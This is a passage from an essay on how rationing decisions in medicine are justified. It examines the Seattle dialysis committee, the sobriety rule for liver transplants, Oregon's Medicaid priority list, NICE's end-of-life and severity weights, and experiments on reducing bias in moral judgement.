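In each row, people were much more willing to pass over a patient with the feature than to approve of counting that feature against a patient. As with the surgeon, they accepted in particular cases what they were reluctant to state as a general rule. Having to choose between patients can't explain this, because Wilkinson's respondents could have tossed a coin.

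Part of the difference must come from how the patients were described. Chan's participants read only that one patient was older than the other, while Wilkinson's compared specific ages, such as 82 and 55. When the ages were 72 and 71, 65 per cent of Wilkinson's respondents chose to toss the coin. The disabilities also differed in severity, and in Wilkinson's other disability questions about as many people chose the coin as chose the less disabled patient. Some of Chan's participants may also have read frailty or a poor chance of survival as a sign of greater need. 28 per cent thought that a low chance of survival should count in a patient's favour.

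In an earlier survey, Chan and colleagues asked 525 people to list the features a doctor should consider. Age was the most common answer, given by 81 per cent, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Of the explanations for choosing it, 64 per cent were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and only 7 per cent were non-medical.

If the preference for the young rested only on medical reasons, it should disappear when the patients' medical prospects are equal. Wilkinson and colleagues told their respondents that the two patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy, and large majorities still chose the younger one. Even more did so when the older patient was also less likely to survive, so prognosis mattered too. Many people therefore probably preferred the young partly for non-medical reasons. But the choices and the explanations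 came from different people, and some of Wilkinson's respondents may have doubted that a patient of 82 would live as long as one of 55.

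## Real decisions about rationed treatment

Doctors and officials who ration treatment leave records, such as committee rules, published guidance and survival figures. Their decisions have consequences that survey answers lack, but nobody varies the patients at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a particular choice. One way to check whether a stated reason mattered is to look at what the decision-makers did when it stopped applying or failed a test. It probably mattered to them if they changed course, and probably mattered less if they carried on and found another reason.

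### The Seattle dialysis committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine in Seattle, devised a plastic tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that nurses could connect the patient to an artificial kidney twice a week for life. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with three beds. It could treat up to 12 patients, but 60 needed a place, according to University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis*.

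The county medical society appointed seven unpaid volunteers to choose among the patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They kept their own names secret and asked not to know the patients' names. Most of what we know about their reasoning comes from an article in *Life* magazine by the reporter Shana Alexander (1962).

Doctors first removed the candidates they thought medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. They also advised the committee to reject all children and everyone over 45, because older patients were prone to other serious complications. They feared that the treatment would terrify a child and perhaps stunt its growth. They also had the non-medical concern that accepting children would mean turning away parents, which they thought a mistake.

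Beyond this the committee had no guidelines. It decided to weigh each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential. It also restricted the programme to residents of Washington state, arguing that their taxes had paid for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary, "but we had to start somewhere!" The members seem to have needed a shorter list first and found the argument about taxes afterwards. Haidt describes people reasoning in this order without realising it, but at least one member of the committee did realise it.

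Alexander published a reconstruction of a meeting where the committee had two places for five candidates. A housewife from Walla Walla would have had to move her family to Seattle, which her husband could not afford. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. A small businessman had three children, and an aircraft worker, already too ill to work, had six. The committee chose the businessman and the aircraft worker.

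In the discussion, committee members repeatedly turned judgements of character into predictions about how a candidate would cope. The surgeon saw the businessman's active role in his church as a sign of moral strength. The housewife said this would help him keep to the treatment, and the lawyer pointed out that it would also help him endure a lingering death. The same fact could support treating him or refusing him, and nobody at the meeting had any evidence that churchgoers kept to the diet better than other people. The labour leader told Alexander that he cared nothing about a man's job, education or wealth, but thought a man ought to have some religion because it indicated character. He also said that a large family would keep a man from giving up.

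Some members admitted how little they had reasoned. The state official said the committee had decided "on a virtually intuitive basis". The minister said the right choice had seemed quite clear to him each time, and that the principle bothered him more than the practice. The lawyer believed in theory that a person's contribution to society should decide who was treated, but he doubted that a symphony would count for more with him than the needs of a woman with six children. The banker had concluded that they were only picking guinea pigs for an experiment, which he called "the way I rationalize my presence on this committee".

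In the UCLA Law Review in 1968, Sanders and Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by its own middle-class values, such as church and voluntary work. In their best-known line, which Proto (2020) quotes, they called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Thoreau, the nineteenth-century writer, never married, lived for two years in a cabin in the woods, and went to jail rather than pay a tax. Proto adds that the committee's approach favoured married white people with children and steady jobs.

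The committee's list of factors supports much of this criticism. A single man without regular work or religion would have scored badly on it whatever the members felt about him. But the members wrote the list down and discussed it with a reporter, so this was mostly open favouritism. If they rationalised, they probably did so by treating churchgoing and family life as signs that a patient would do well. Testing this would have meant asking them to choose between a devout father who often missed appointments and an unbeliever who lived alone and never missed any.

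The evidence is also limited. Members supplied the dialogue from memory, and they wouldn't say how many patients they had considered, so nobody can compare the people they accepted with those they rejected. Doctors had already screened the patients who reached them. In the one meeting we can follow, the members passed over the two candidates whose education was most like a lawyer's or a banker's and chose a manual worker with six children. They may have favoured fathers of large families more than they favoured people like themselves.

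The committee discussed drawing lots, and the surgeon nearly voted for it. The committee dissolved in 1967, after home dialysis freed places at the centre.

### The six-month sobriety rule

Seattle's members mixed character and prognosis in conversation, and in liver transplantation a similar mixture may have become a rule. Before 1983, surgeons rarely gave a new liver to anyone whose own had failed because of drinking. When American hospitals began to do so, they required a period of sobriety beforehand, ranging from two months to two years. By 1997, 85 per cent of US programmes required six months, according to *Why the 6-Month Sobriety Rule for Liver Transplantation Is Being Abandoned*, from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD). Transplant teams had adopted the rule one by one, without any single body imposing it, and insurers and courts accepted it.

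In 1997 the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases and the American Society of Transplant Physicians endorsed the rule that patients should be sober for six months before a liver transplant. They gave two medical reasons. The liver may recover once the patient stops drinking, which would spare him an operation and leave the organ for somebody else. A patient who has stayed sober for six months has also shown that he can probably stay sober after the transplant.

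Other doctors argued openly from responsibility. Moss and Siegler (1991), in *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, proposed that people whose livers failed because of drinking should rank below other candidates. US surgeons performed fewer than 2,000 liver transplants in 1989, while alcohol contributed to at least 36,000 deaths from liver disease in 1985. Moss and Siegler accepted that alcoholism is a disease that nobody is to blame for. But effective treatment existed, and the liver damage took 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking, so they held patients responsible for not seeking help in that time. They thought it fairer to give a first healthy liver to a child born with a fatal liver disease than a second one to a drinker.

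Moss and Siegler also made exceptions that followed from their argument. Drinkers who had never been offered treatment for alcoholism and were now sober could be acceptable candidates, and poor drinkers had a stronger claim than rich ones because they had less access to treatment. Someone who merely disliked alcoholics would have had little reason to make these exceptions. Their other argument was that treating alcoholics equally might make the public less willing to support transplants. In a national poll, people had given life-saving treatment for alcoholic liver disease the lowest priority. Moss and Siegler conceded that the majority might be wrong, but thought its "moral intuition" deserved serious weight.

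So a leading medical journal had published the argument from desert. Did other doctors hold the same view and defend it as a prediction?

The claim that livers recover has good support for one group of patients. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* (Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 633 people with advanced alcohol-related cirrhosis. Of these, 31 per cent stopped drinking and improved so much that their main complications went away. A transplant team that asks such patients to wait may save some of them from major surgery.

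The prediction about future drinking is much weaker. In early data from Pittsburgh that Moss and Siegler cite, 43 per cent of patients who had been sober for less than six months drank again after the transplant, compared with 11.5 per cent of all patients. Later studies found that length of sobriety correlated poorly with relapse. In one that the AASLD describes, it predicted relapse with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 40 per cent. If 30 of 100 patients would drink again, a test with those figures would pick out 24 of them, but it would also wrongly pick out 42 of the 70 who would stay sober. When each patient who relapsed was compared with each who did not, the one who relapsed had been sober for less time in about 60 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

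The rule was hardest to defend for severe alcoholic hepatitis, an acute inflammation of the liver. About 70 per cent of patients who don't respond to drugs die within six months, most of them in the first two months. A doctor who tells these patients to wait six months and see whether the liver recovers is in effect refusing them.

Mathurin and colleagues (2011), in *Early liver transplantation for severe alcoholic hepatitis*, tried giving such patients transplants without the wait. Seven centres chose 26 people who were having their first episode, had supportive families and no other severe illness, and were committed to giving up alcohol. The researchers compared them with similar patients who did not get a transplant.

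| | Early transplant | No transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months | 77% | 23% |
| Margin (one standard error) | ±8 points | ±8 points |

The advantage lasted through two years of follow-up. Three of the 26 went back to drinking, none of them within the first 700 days.

The study was not randomised, so the transplant patients may have differed from the others in ways the matching did not account for, such as family support. But family support can't do much for a liver that has stopped working, so selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 54 points. The finding on relapse is much less general, because the centres accepted fewer than 2 per cent of the patients admitted with severe alcoholic hepatitis and chose them partly because they seemed likely to stay sober.

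Later results mostly agree about survival. *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* (Mega, Franchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an American study of 147 patients at 12 centres, 94 per cent were alive after one year and 84 per cent after three. The results on drinking are more mixed. The French and Belgian QuickTrans study found that 34 per cent of patients drank again after an early transplant, compared with 25 per cent after a standard one. Survival was similar, but Ferrarese and colleagues point out that the study failed to show that early transplantation was no worse for drinking. The doctors who worried about relapse therefore had some basis for their concern, although sustained harmful drinking was fairly uncommon in both groups.

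American surgeons performed 805 liver transplants for alcohol-related disease in 2011 and 2,534 in 2023. Part of the increase is due to the disease becoming more common, but most US programmes have also stopped requiring a fixed period of sobriety. Germany still generally requires six months of sobriety from patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis, but since 2015 an outside commission has been able to allow exceptions.

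That change is the best evidence that many doctors believed the medical reason they had given, because it came after new medical evidence undermined that reason. Doctors who were only using prognosis to hide a judgement of blame would probably have kept the rule and looked for another justification.

There is also evidence that blame influenced the rule. Transplant teams accepted patients with hepatitis C and autoimmune hepatitis, although, according to the AASLD, before modern drugs those diseases came back in the new liver more often than drinkers returned to drinking. If the aim was to protect the organ, recurrence should have counted equally whatever its cause. The AASLD also cites a survey in which a substantial number of doctors and medical students did not agree that patients who had stopped drinking had the same right to a transplant as patients with fatty liver disease who had joined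 a weight-loss programme. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis*, a 2018 analysis of earlier studies, lists unease about "self-inflicted disease" alongside the medical reasons for the rule.

Mega and colleagues describe how blame could survive among doctors who reject moralising, as an expectation that drinkers will miss appointments or that "they will drink the graft away". *The dual role dilemma of liver transplantation health care professionals* (Binder, Fenchel and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with 11 German transplant professionals, offers only a hint that blame can influence such predictions. Those who saw themselves mainly as monitors of patients' abstinence tended to have negative assumptions about the patients, while those who saw themselves mainly as therapists felt burdened by the abstinence rule. The study was small and did not check whether the assumptions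 were accurate.

Tu, Nephew and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Survival of Liver Transplantation in Alcohol-Associated Liver Disease*, analysed insurance claims for 373,025 Americans, of whom 3,453 received a transplant. After adjusting for age, sex, race and other illnesses, they found that patients with a recorded alcohol use disorder had less than half the odds of getting one. The difference could reflect doctors' fear of relapse, their belief that drinkers were undeserving, or the fact that some patients were still drinking and never asked for a transplant, so these records can't establish the reason either.

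The most likely explanation is that the rule suited people with different motives. It had a sound medical purpose for patients with cirrhosis. For those with severe hepatitis, the hope of recovery could not justify it, and predictions of relapse were too unreliable to justify letting most of them die. The rule's long use for these patients suggests that beliefs about who deserved treatment helped keep it in place, but nobody knows how many doctors were influenced by them.

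### Oregon's priority list

Oregon tried to begin with a calculation instead. In 1987 its legislature stopped Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, from paying for most organ transplants. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was still raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, defended the cut, arguing that the same money could give basic care to many more people. In 1989 the legislature created an 11-member commission to rank medical services by priority. Medicaid would then cover everyone below the poverty line, but only for services above a cut-off that depended on the budget.

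The commission's first list, of May 1990, ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by this formula:

priority score = cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in health × years the improvement lasts)

A lower score meant a higher priority. Doctors estimated what each treatment would achieve, and the commission converted these estimates to a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). It based the conversion on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated how bad various symptoms and limitations would be.

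The list put capping a tooth one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the mother. The physician David Hadorn (1991) set out the figures in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. The surgery cost $4,015 and produced an improvement of 0.71 for 48 years, or about $118 per year of full health (4,015 ÷ (0.71 × 48)). The cap produced an improvement of only 0.08 for four years, but it was so cheap, at $38.10, that its cost per year of full health was slightly lower before rounding.

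The formula implied that the price of one operation to save a woman's life would pay for about 105 tooth caps, and that all those caps together would do roughly as much good. Most people reject that conclusion even when they understand it. In *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996) found that when choosing whom to treat, people gave severe conditions far more priority than their own ratings of those conditions implied.

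Hadorn explained the reaction by the rule of rescue, a phrase the ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in *Bentham in a Box* (1986). Jonsen saw that the urge to rescue a particular person, even at great expense, would interfere with any attempt to judge medical technology by its total benefits. Hadorn argued that this had happened in Oregon, and that no ranking could last if it put minor treatments above life-saving ones.

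The commission withdrew the list. By 1991 it had a new list of 709 pairs, in which cost had almost no influence on the order. Commissioners first ranked 17 broad categories by their own judgement of how much each mattered to individuals and to society. The top category was treatment that brings full recovery from acute conditions that would otherwise be fatal. They ordered treatments within each category mainly by benefit, then moved by hand any that still seemed out of place.

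Commissioners also blamed the first list on bad data, with some justification. David Eddy, a doctor who specialised in such analyses, argued at the time that Oregon had used faulty cost figures and lumped very different patients together, which made the exercise a poor test of cost-effectiveness. But if bad data had been the whole problem, the obvious remedy was to correct the figures and run the formula again, and the commission changed the method instead. That choice suggests the commissioners would have distrusted almost any calculation that put the tooth first. It doesn't prove that their complaint about data was an excuse, because the legislature was waiting and they had little time to collect better numbers.

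Hadorn's explanation also needs amending, because the commissioners were ranking treatments for future patients and had no particular person to rescue. We can't tell from the surviving lists whether they imagined such a person when they read "ectopic pregnancy" or held a general principle that preventing death comes before relieving minor discomfort, which they could have defended without picturing anyone.

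The federal government rejected the plan in 1992, objecting that the survey ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people and so might break the new law against disability discrimination. Oregon removed the ratings, won approval in 1993 and started the scheme in 1994. By then its officials had dropped the measures of cost and quality of life used to calculate the first list.

### Cancer and end-of-life drugs in England

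England kept its formula for deciding which treatments to fund, but added exceptions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their price. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. For many years it normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Money spent on treatments above that level would probably have done more good for other patients.

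New cancer drugs often cost far more. In August 2008 NICE provisionally rejected four drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and patients, doctors and newspapers protested. In January 2009 NICE told its committees to give extra weight to treatments that extended life by at least three months for small groups of patients who would otherwise live less than two years. In practice this let the committees accept treatments costing about £50,000 per QALY. In March NICE approved sunitinib, one of the four drugs.

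The government went further in 2010 and created the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. It had spent about £1.27 billion when it closed in its original form in 2016. Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017), in *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, examined the 47 drug uses the fund covered in early 2015. Trials had found that patients lived significantly longer in only 18 of them.

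Officials justified the special treatment by appealing to what the public valued. Michael Rawlins, then NICE's chairman, wrote with colleagues in 2010 that people place special value on even a few extra months at the end of life, provided the patient is reasonably comfortable. This is a claim about public opinion, so researchers can check it by asking people, which they can't do for most of the reasons given in this case or the others.

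In *Societal views on NICE, Cancer Drugs Fund and value-based pricing criteria for prioritising medicines*, Linley and Hughes (2013) asked 4,118 British adults to divide a fixed budget between groups of patients who differed in one respect, such as whether they had cancer or another disease. People supported spending more on severe illnesses and on illnesses with no other treatment. They did not support extra spending on patients at the end of life, or a separate fund for cancer.

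Because the wording of a survey can easily change the answer, Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo (2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether people value treatment at the end of life more highly. Eight had results consistent with this, 11 did not, and the other four were mixed or unclear. The public may hold the value that NICE cited, but the evidence did not justify officials in saying so confidently.

The timing suggests that protests over particular drugs prompted the change and that the general principle came afterwards, which would fit the first two parts of the three-part test for rationalisation. But the protests were also some evidence of public opinion, and an official who read angry newspaper coverage every day could sincerely conclude that the public cared specially about dying patients. He would have been wrong to infer support for a rule from sympathy in single cases. Support for the rule can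 be weaker, as it was with the surgeon and the unemployed man, particularly when survey respondents are reminded that the money comes from other patients. Without private papers or interviews from the time, we can't tell whether officials believed the claim before they needed it to justify the change.

NICE has since moved closer to what the surveys support. In 2022 it replaced the end-of-life rule with extra weight for severity, whatever the disease. To measure severity, it estimates the QALYs patients lose to their illness, both as a total and as a share of the QALYs they would otherwise have had left, and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

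| Weight on each QALY gained | QALYs lost | Share of remaining QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 12 | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

A woman of 50 who would have had 20 QALYs ahead of her but now has 1.5 loses 18.5 and gets a weight of 1.7. A man of 85 who would have had 4 but now has 0.5 loses only 3.5, but this is 88 per cent of what he would have had, so his weight is 1.2. With a threshold of £30,000, NICE can pay £51,000 for each unweighted QALY at the highest weight, about what the old rule allowed. In December 2025 the government announced, as part of a trade deal with the United States, that the normal threshold range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. The Cancer Drugs Fund still exists, but since 2016 it has mainly paid for promising drugs for a limited time while NICE collects better evidence.

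Surveys give reasonable support for the idea that severity should count, but not for these particular weights. NICE openly chose them so that the new rule would cost about as much overall as the old one. Some cancer drugs that would have had the full end-of-life weight under the old rule now get only 1.2. In 2024 NICE rejected one of these, a treatment for advanced breast cancer called Enhertu, and patients' groups began campaigning to change the rule.

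## Tests of methods meant to improve these judgements

NICE, Oregon and the transplant programmes changed their rules after protests or new medical evidence. Psychologists have instead tried to change how people think before they decide. An experiment can show that a method changes people's answers, but it is harder to show that the new answers are better, because there is no way to verify which patient should have had the ventilator. The most convincing tests check whether the method removes an influence that almost everyone would call irrelevant, such as the judge's own age or the order of the questions.

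### The veil of ignorance

A 68-year-old committee member may sincerely believe that ventilators should go to whoever arrives first, but might have believed something else at 28. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that people choosing the principles of a just society should imagine that they don't know whether they are rich or poor, healthy or ill, talented or not. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they could not choose principles to suit themselves.

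Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tried a version of this exercise on Americans during a peak of the pandemic. Participants read about hospital staff who are preparing a 65-year-old for the last ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives. The ventilator would work equally well for either patient, and whoever gets it will live to 80. One group said whether it was morally acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. The other group first imagined having a 50 per cent chance of being each patient and said what they would want the doctor to do, thinking only of themselves, before answering the same moral question.

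In the first study, with 414 people, 66 per cent of those who did the exercise accepted choosing the younger patient, compared with 53 per cent of those who did not do it. In a repeat with 1,256 people, which was large enough to compare age groups, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent.

| Participant's age | Accepted choosing the younger patient, without the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
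| 18–30 | 66% of 292 | 62% of 199 |
| 31–59 | 47% of 399 | 61% of 256 |
| 60 and over | 33% of 73 | 62% of 37 |

Without the exercise, the youngest participants were twice as likely as the oldest to accept choosing the younger patient, but after it the age groups hardly differed. If a judge's own age has no bearing on which patient has the better claim, the smaller gap is an improvement, whichever patient one favours.

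The figure for the over-60s comes from only 37 people, though. The researchers excluded another 37 who did the exercise but failed a comprehension check. In the group that skipped the exercise, only 9 of 82 failed, but they had one check to pass instead of two. With everyone included, 55 per cent of the older people accepted choosing the younger patient after the exercise, still well above 33 per cent. But a hospital using the method would have to explain it better.

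We also can't be sure that the older people were serving themselves. They may care more than younger people about respecting a queue for reasons unrelated to their own survival, and researchers can't randomly assign people an age to rule this out. Removing self-interest should also have made the youngest participants less keen on saving the young, but their figure fell by only four points, which could be due to chance.

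The exercise invites a simple sum. For someone with an even chance of being either patient, the average number of further years of life is:

- if the 65-year-old gets the ventilator: (0.5 × 15) + (0.5 × 0) = 7.5 years
- if the 25-year-old gets it: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 55) = 27.5 years

Tossing a coin between the patients would give 17.5 years. Anyone who wants as many years as possible should therefore want the doctor to choose the 25-year-old.

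A critic can reply that the exercise determines the answer in advance, because people who have equal odds of being anyone affected and think only of themselves do best by choosing whatever produces the largest total benefit. The same applies to the footbridge case, which some of the same researchers used in earlier work published in 2019. Someone who could be any of the six people has a five in six chance of living if a bystander pushes the man, and a one in six chance otherwise. People who oppose pushing because it uses a man as a means, or who think the 65-year-old's place in the queue gives him a claim, can't express this behind the veil because their objection isn't about what they would want for themselves.

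The critic is right that Rawls didn't use equal odds. He thought that people behind the veil should guard against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi gave them equal odds and drew a utilitarian conclusion. In this ventilator case both approaches lead to the same choice, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. So we can't tell from the experiment whether participants were adding up years or avoiding the worst result.

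One of the 2019 experiments tested whether equal odds matter, but showing that they do doesn't answer the critic, who complains about the equal odds themselves. In it, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and a comparison group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups had to think about probabilities and picture themselves in other people's positions, but the group with equal odds of being any of the ten people was more willing to approve of saving the nine. This rules out the idea that any exercise with numbers would have the same effect. But some of the difference may have come from the comparison group, whose odds gave them a selfish reason to save the passenger.

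Changing the patients would be a better test. Suppose the 65-year-old would still gain 15 years, but the 25-year-old has another illness and would gain only five. Treating the older patient now gives the higher expected gain, 7.5 years against 2.5. If the exercise works by removing self-interest, young and old participants should again give similar answers, with most choosing the older patient. This should not happen if the exercise just makes people favour the young.

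The exercise doesn't dictate people's moral answers. Among the participants aged 18 to 30 who did it, 83 per cent wanted the doctor to choose the younger patient when thinking of themselves, but only 62 per cent then called that choice acceptable. At least a fifth must have thought that morality required something other than what they would want behind the veil. Huang and colleagues recommend the method to people who already accept its idea of impartiality, and don't claim that hospitals should favour the young. This is reasonable, because for anyone else the overall rise from 53 to 61 per cent is a change in people's answers but not necessarily an improvement.

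### Reflection

Reflection is supposed to correct hasty emotional reactions. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to put people in a reflective mood with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though the tempting answer is 10. Some participants did the puzzles before judging three sacrificial dilemmas, and others did them afterwards. In one dilemma, a mother must smother her crying baby or soldiers will find and kill everyone hiding with her, including the baby.

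People who did the puzzles first found such killings more acceptable, as Greene's theory predicts. But the analysis covered only 92 people across the two groups, and the result barely reached significance (p = .05). *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) describes two later attempts to repeat the experiment, by Attie and Knobe and by Fereday, and adds Pereira's own. The ratings run from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

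| Experiment | Participants | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday, 2019 | About 80 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira, 2023 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

None of the three later differences was significant. Weighted by sample size, they average almost exactly zero, and the combined sample of about 540 people was very probably big enough to detect an effect as large as the original. Pereira at first reproduced another original finding, that people who solved more of the puzzles before judging gave more consequentialist answers. The correlation was no longer significant after he removed one participant, who had finished the whole survey in 95 seconds with a perfect score. He also mentions a successful 2014 replication by Paxton's own group, but it used a different dilemma and apparently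 only 17 people. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in its atlas of replications, lists two failures, but these are probably the same studies by Pereira and by Attie and Knobe.

The result of the second experiment in the 2012 paper has not been replicated either. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that consensual sex between adult siblings is acceptable, and the strength of the argument seemed to matter more when they had time to think about it. Herec and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated this with 347 Czech students and then with 717. Two minutes of thinking time did not change the effect of the argument in either group. In the larger group, the strong argument persuaded people slightly more than the weak one, with or without the extra time.

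Asking people to think of reasons works more reliably, but it produces a different change. In the first two experiments by Ng and colleagues, people who thought of reasons paid more attention to moral norms, but any kind of extra thought might have had the same effect. Their third experiment, with 503 people in Britain, therefore had some participants go with their gut, some stop to think about their gut reactions, and some stop to think of reasons. On a scale from 0, where norms made no difference to the answers, to a maximum of 1, the three groups scored 0.61, 0.59 and 0.67 respectively. The increase evidently came from looking for reasons rather than from extra thought alone. Sensitivity to consequences was about the same in all three groups. Thinking of reasons had not raised it in the first experiment either, and had raised it only slightly in the second, from 0.29 to 0.32.

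Whether this is progress depends on one's view of the norms. The people who looked for reasons may also have moved towards answers they could defend, since only they had been told that they would have to explain themselves, and "killing is wrong" is easier to say to a stranger than "the baby had to die". *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people who reflect more tend to be more sensitive to both norms and consequences, but reflective people differ from others in many ways that a survey instruction cannot reproduce.

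### Warnings and the duty to explain

Committees usually make members justify their votes, hoping this will make them decide more carefully. A hospital could also warn members about bias beforehand. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports five preregistered studies of these two methods. Both seemed promising because earlier research had found that they reduced people's tendency to think better of those who share their attitudes.

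In their first study, participants typed out tongue twisters and were told that they had made nearly twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then chose how to divide a £1 penalty between the two. The researchers had invented both the decider and the other participant, and used automated chat messages to make them convincing. In the fair version, the real participant lost 75p and the more accurate invented one lost 25p. In the unfair version, the amounts were swapped. Participants then rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7.

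People who received no warning rated the unfair decider, who had saved them 50p, above the fair one, by 4.35 to 3.88. People who had first read about the self-interest bias and how to avoid it rated the unfair decider at 4.06 and the fair one at 4.32. The researchers had predicted that the warning would make the two ratings equal, and the remaining difference could be chance. But an impartial judge should surely rate the fair decider higher. The warning stopped people from favouring an unfair decider who benefited them, but it didn't clearly lead them to prefer the fair one.

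The later studies were less encouraging. Three of them used stories about cheating, bribery or copied software instead of money, and varied whether the wrongdoing helped the participant.

| Study | Participants | Method | Did it reduce the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 688 | Warning about self-interest | Yes |
| 2 | 967 | Written justification | No |
| 3 | 644 | Recorded interview to come | No |
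| 4 | 628 | Interview to come, with reasons based on justice | No more than an ordinary interview |
| 5 | 641 | Warning, interview or both | No |

In the fifth study, more than 95 per cent of participants correctly answered each of the two questions checking that they understood the warning, yet participants still rated wrongdoers more kindly when the wrongdoing helped them (3.04 against 2.67). Lu and colleagues suspect that the result differed from the first study's because participants there could compare an unfair decider with a fair one, whereas everyone in the fifth study's stories had done something wrong. If so, the warning may work only when the fair option is obvious, which is when people need it least.

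Lu and colleagues also suggest that the duty to explain may prompt people to rationalise, because those who don't know what influenced them can easily find a respectable reason. Their second study offers some support for this, since participants who gained from the unfair decision thought it fairer than the others thought the fair one. Still, the duty to explain didn't make the bias worse, as it might have if it mainly encouraged excuses. The pressure to explain may just have been weak, since the participants were anonymous online workers and the interview wouldn't affect their pay. A doctor whose colleagues will read her reasons is under more pressure. These studies also measured opinions of wrongdoers, so they don't show how accountability affects the choice between two patients.

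### Expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers who have spent years on these dilemmas are less swayed by the order in which they read the cases. People tend to judge throwing a switch more harshly if they have first read about pushing a man off a footbridge. Philosophers showed this effect about as strongly as two comparison groups did. The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. When the switch came first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent when the switch came second.

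If philosophers had derived their verdicts from that doctrine, the order of the cases should not have changed their support for it. Some of them seem to have judged the cases first and then chosen a principle to match, as Haidt would expect.

The two researchers then tried to remove the effect, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This doubled the median time spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98. Reflection again changed people's answers, making them less likely to give both cases the same rating (39 per cent against 54), but the order of the cases affected those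 answers just as much.

Specialist knowledge didn't help either. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two cases the same rating when they saw the switch case first, and 56 per cent did when they saw it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. There were so few specialists that the larger difference among them could be chance, but there was no sign that the order affected them less. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected than the rest.

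Wording mattered even more than order. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can save 200 for certain, or take a gamble with a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Both options save 200 people on average. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers preferred the gamble when the researchers described the results as lives saved, and 79 per cent when they described the same results as deaths. Among other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

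The later study did not reproduce the 2012 finding about principles, however: 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect when the switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second. Another of its results is more suggestive of rationalisation. Some participants read about pushing the man by hand, while others read about dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. Both acts use him as a means, so double effect condemns them equally. But among non-philosophers, 60 per cent of those who read about the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50 per cent of those who read about the trapdoor. Some who read about the push may have recoiled from the physical contact and then endorsed a principle about intentions to explain their reaction. Philosophers differed in the same direction, by 63 to 57 per cent, but this could easily be chance.

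Later research is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five known biases on moral philosophers and lay people. In one story, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Lay people agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned the five swimmers than when it mentioned the fisherman. Moral philosophers showed no significant effect here, but they did in a case like the disease one. Across all five biases, the wording affected both groups, and the philosophers' apparent advantage was small enough to be chance. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can work out by reflection alone which biases philosophers will resist.

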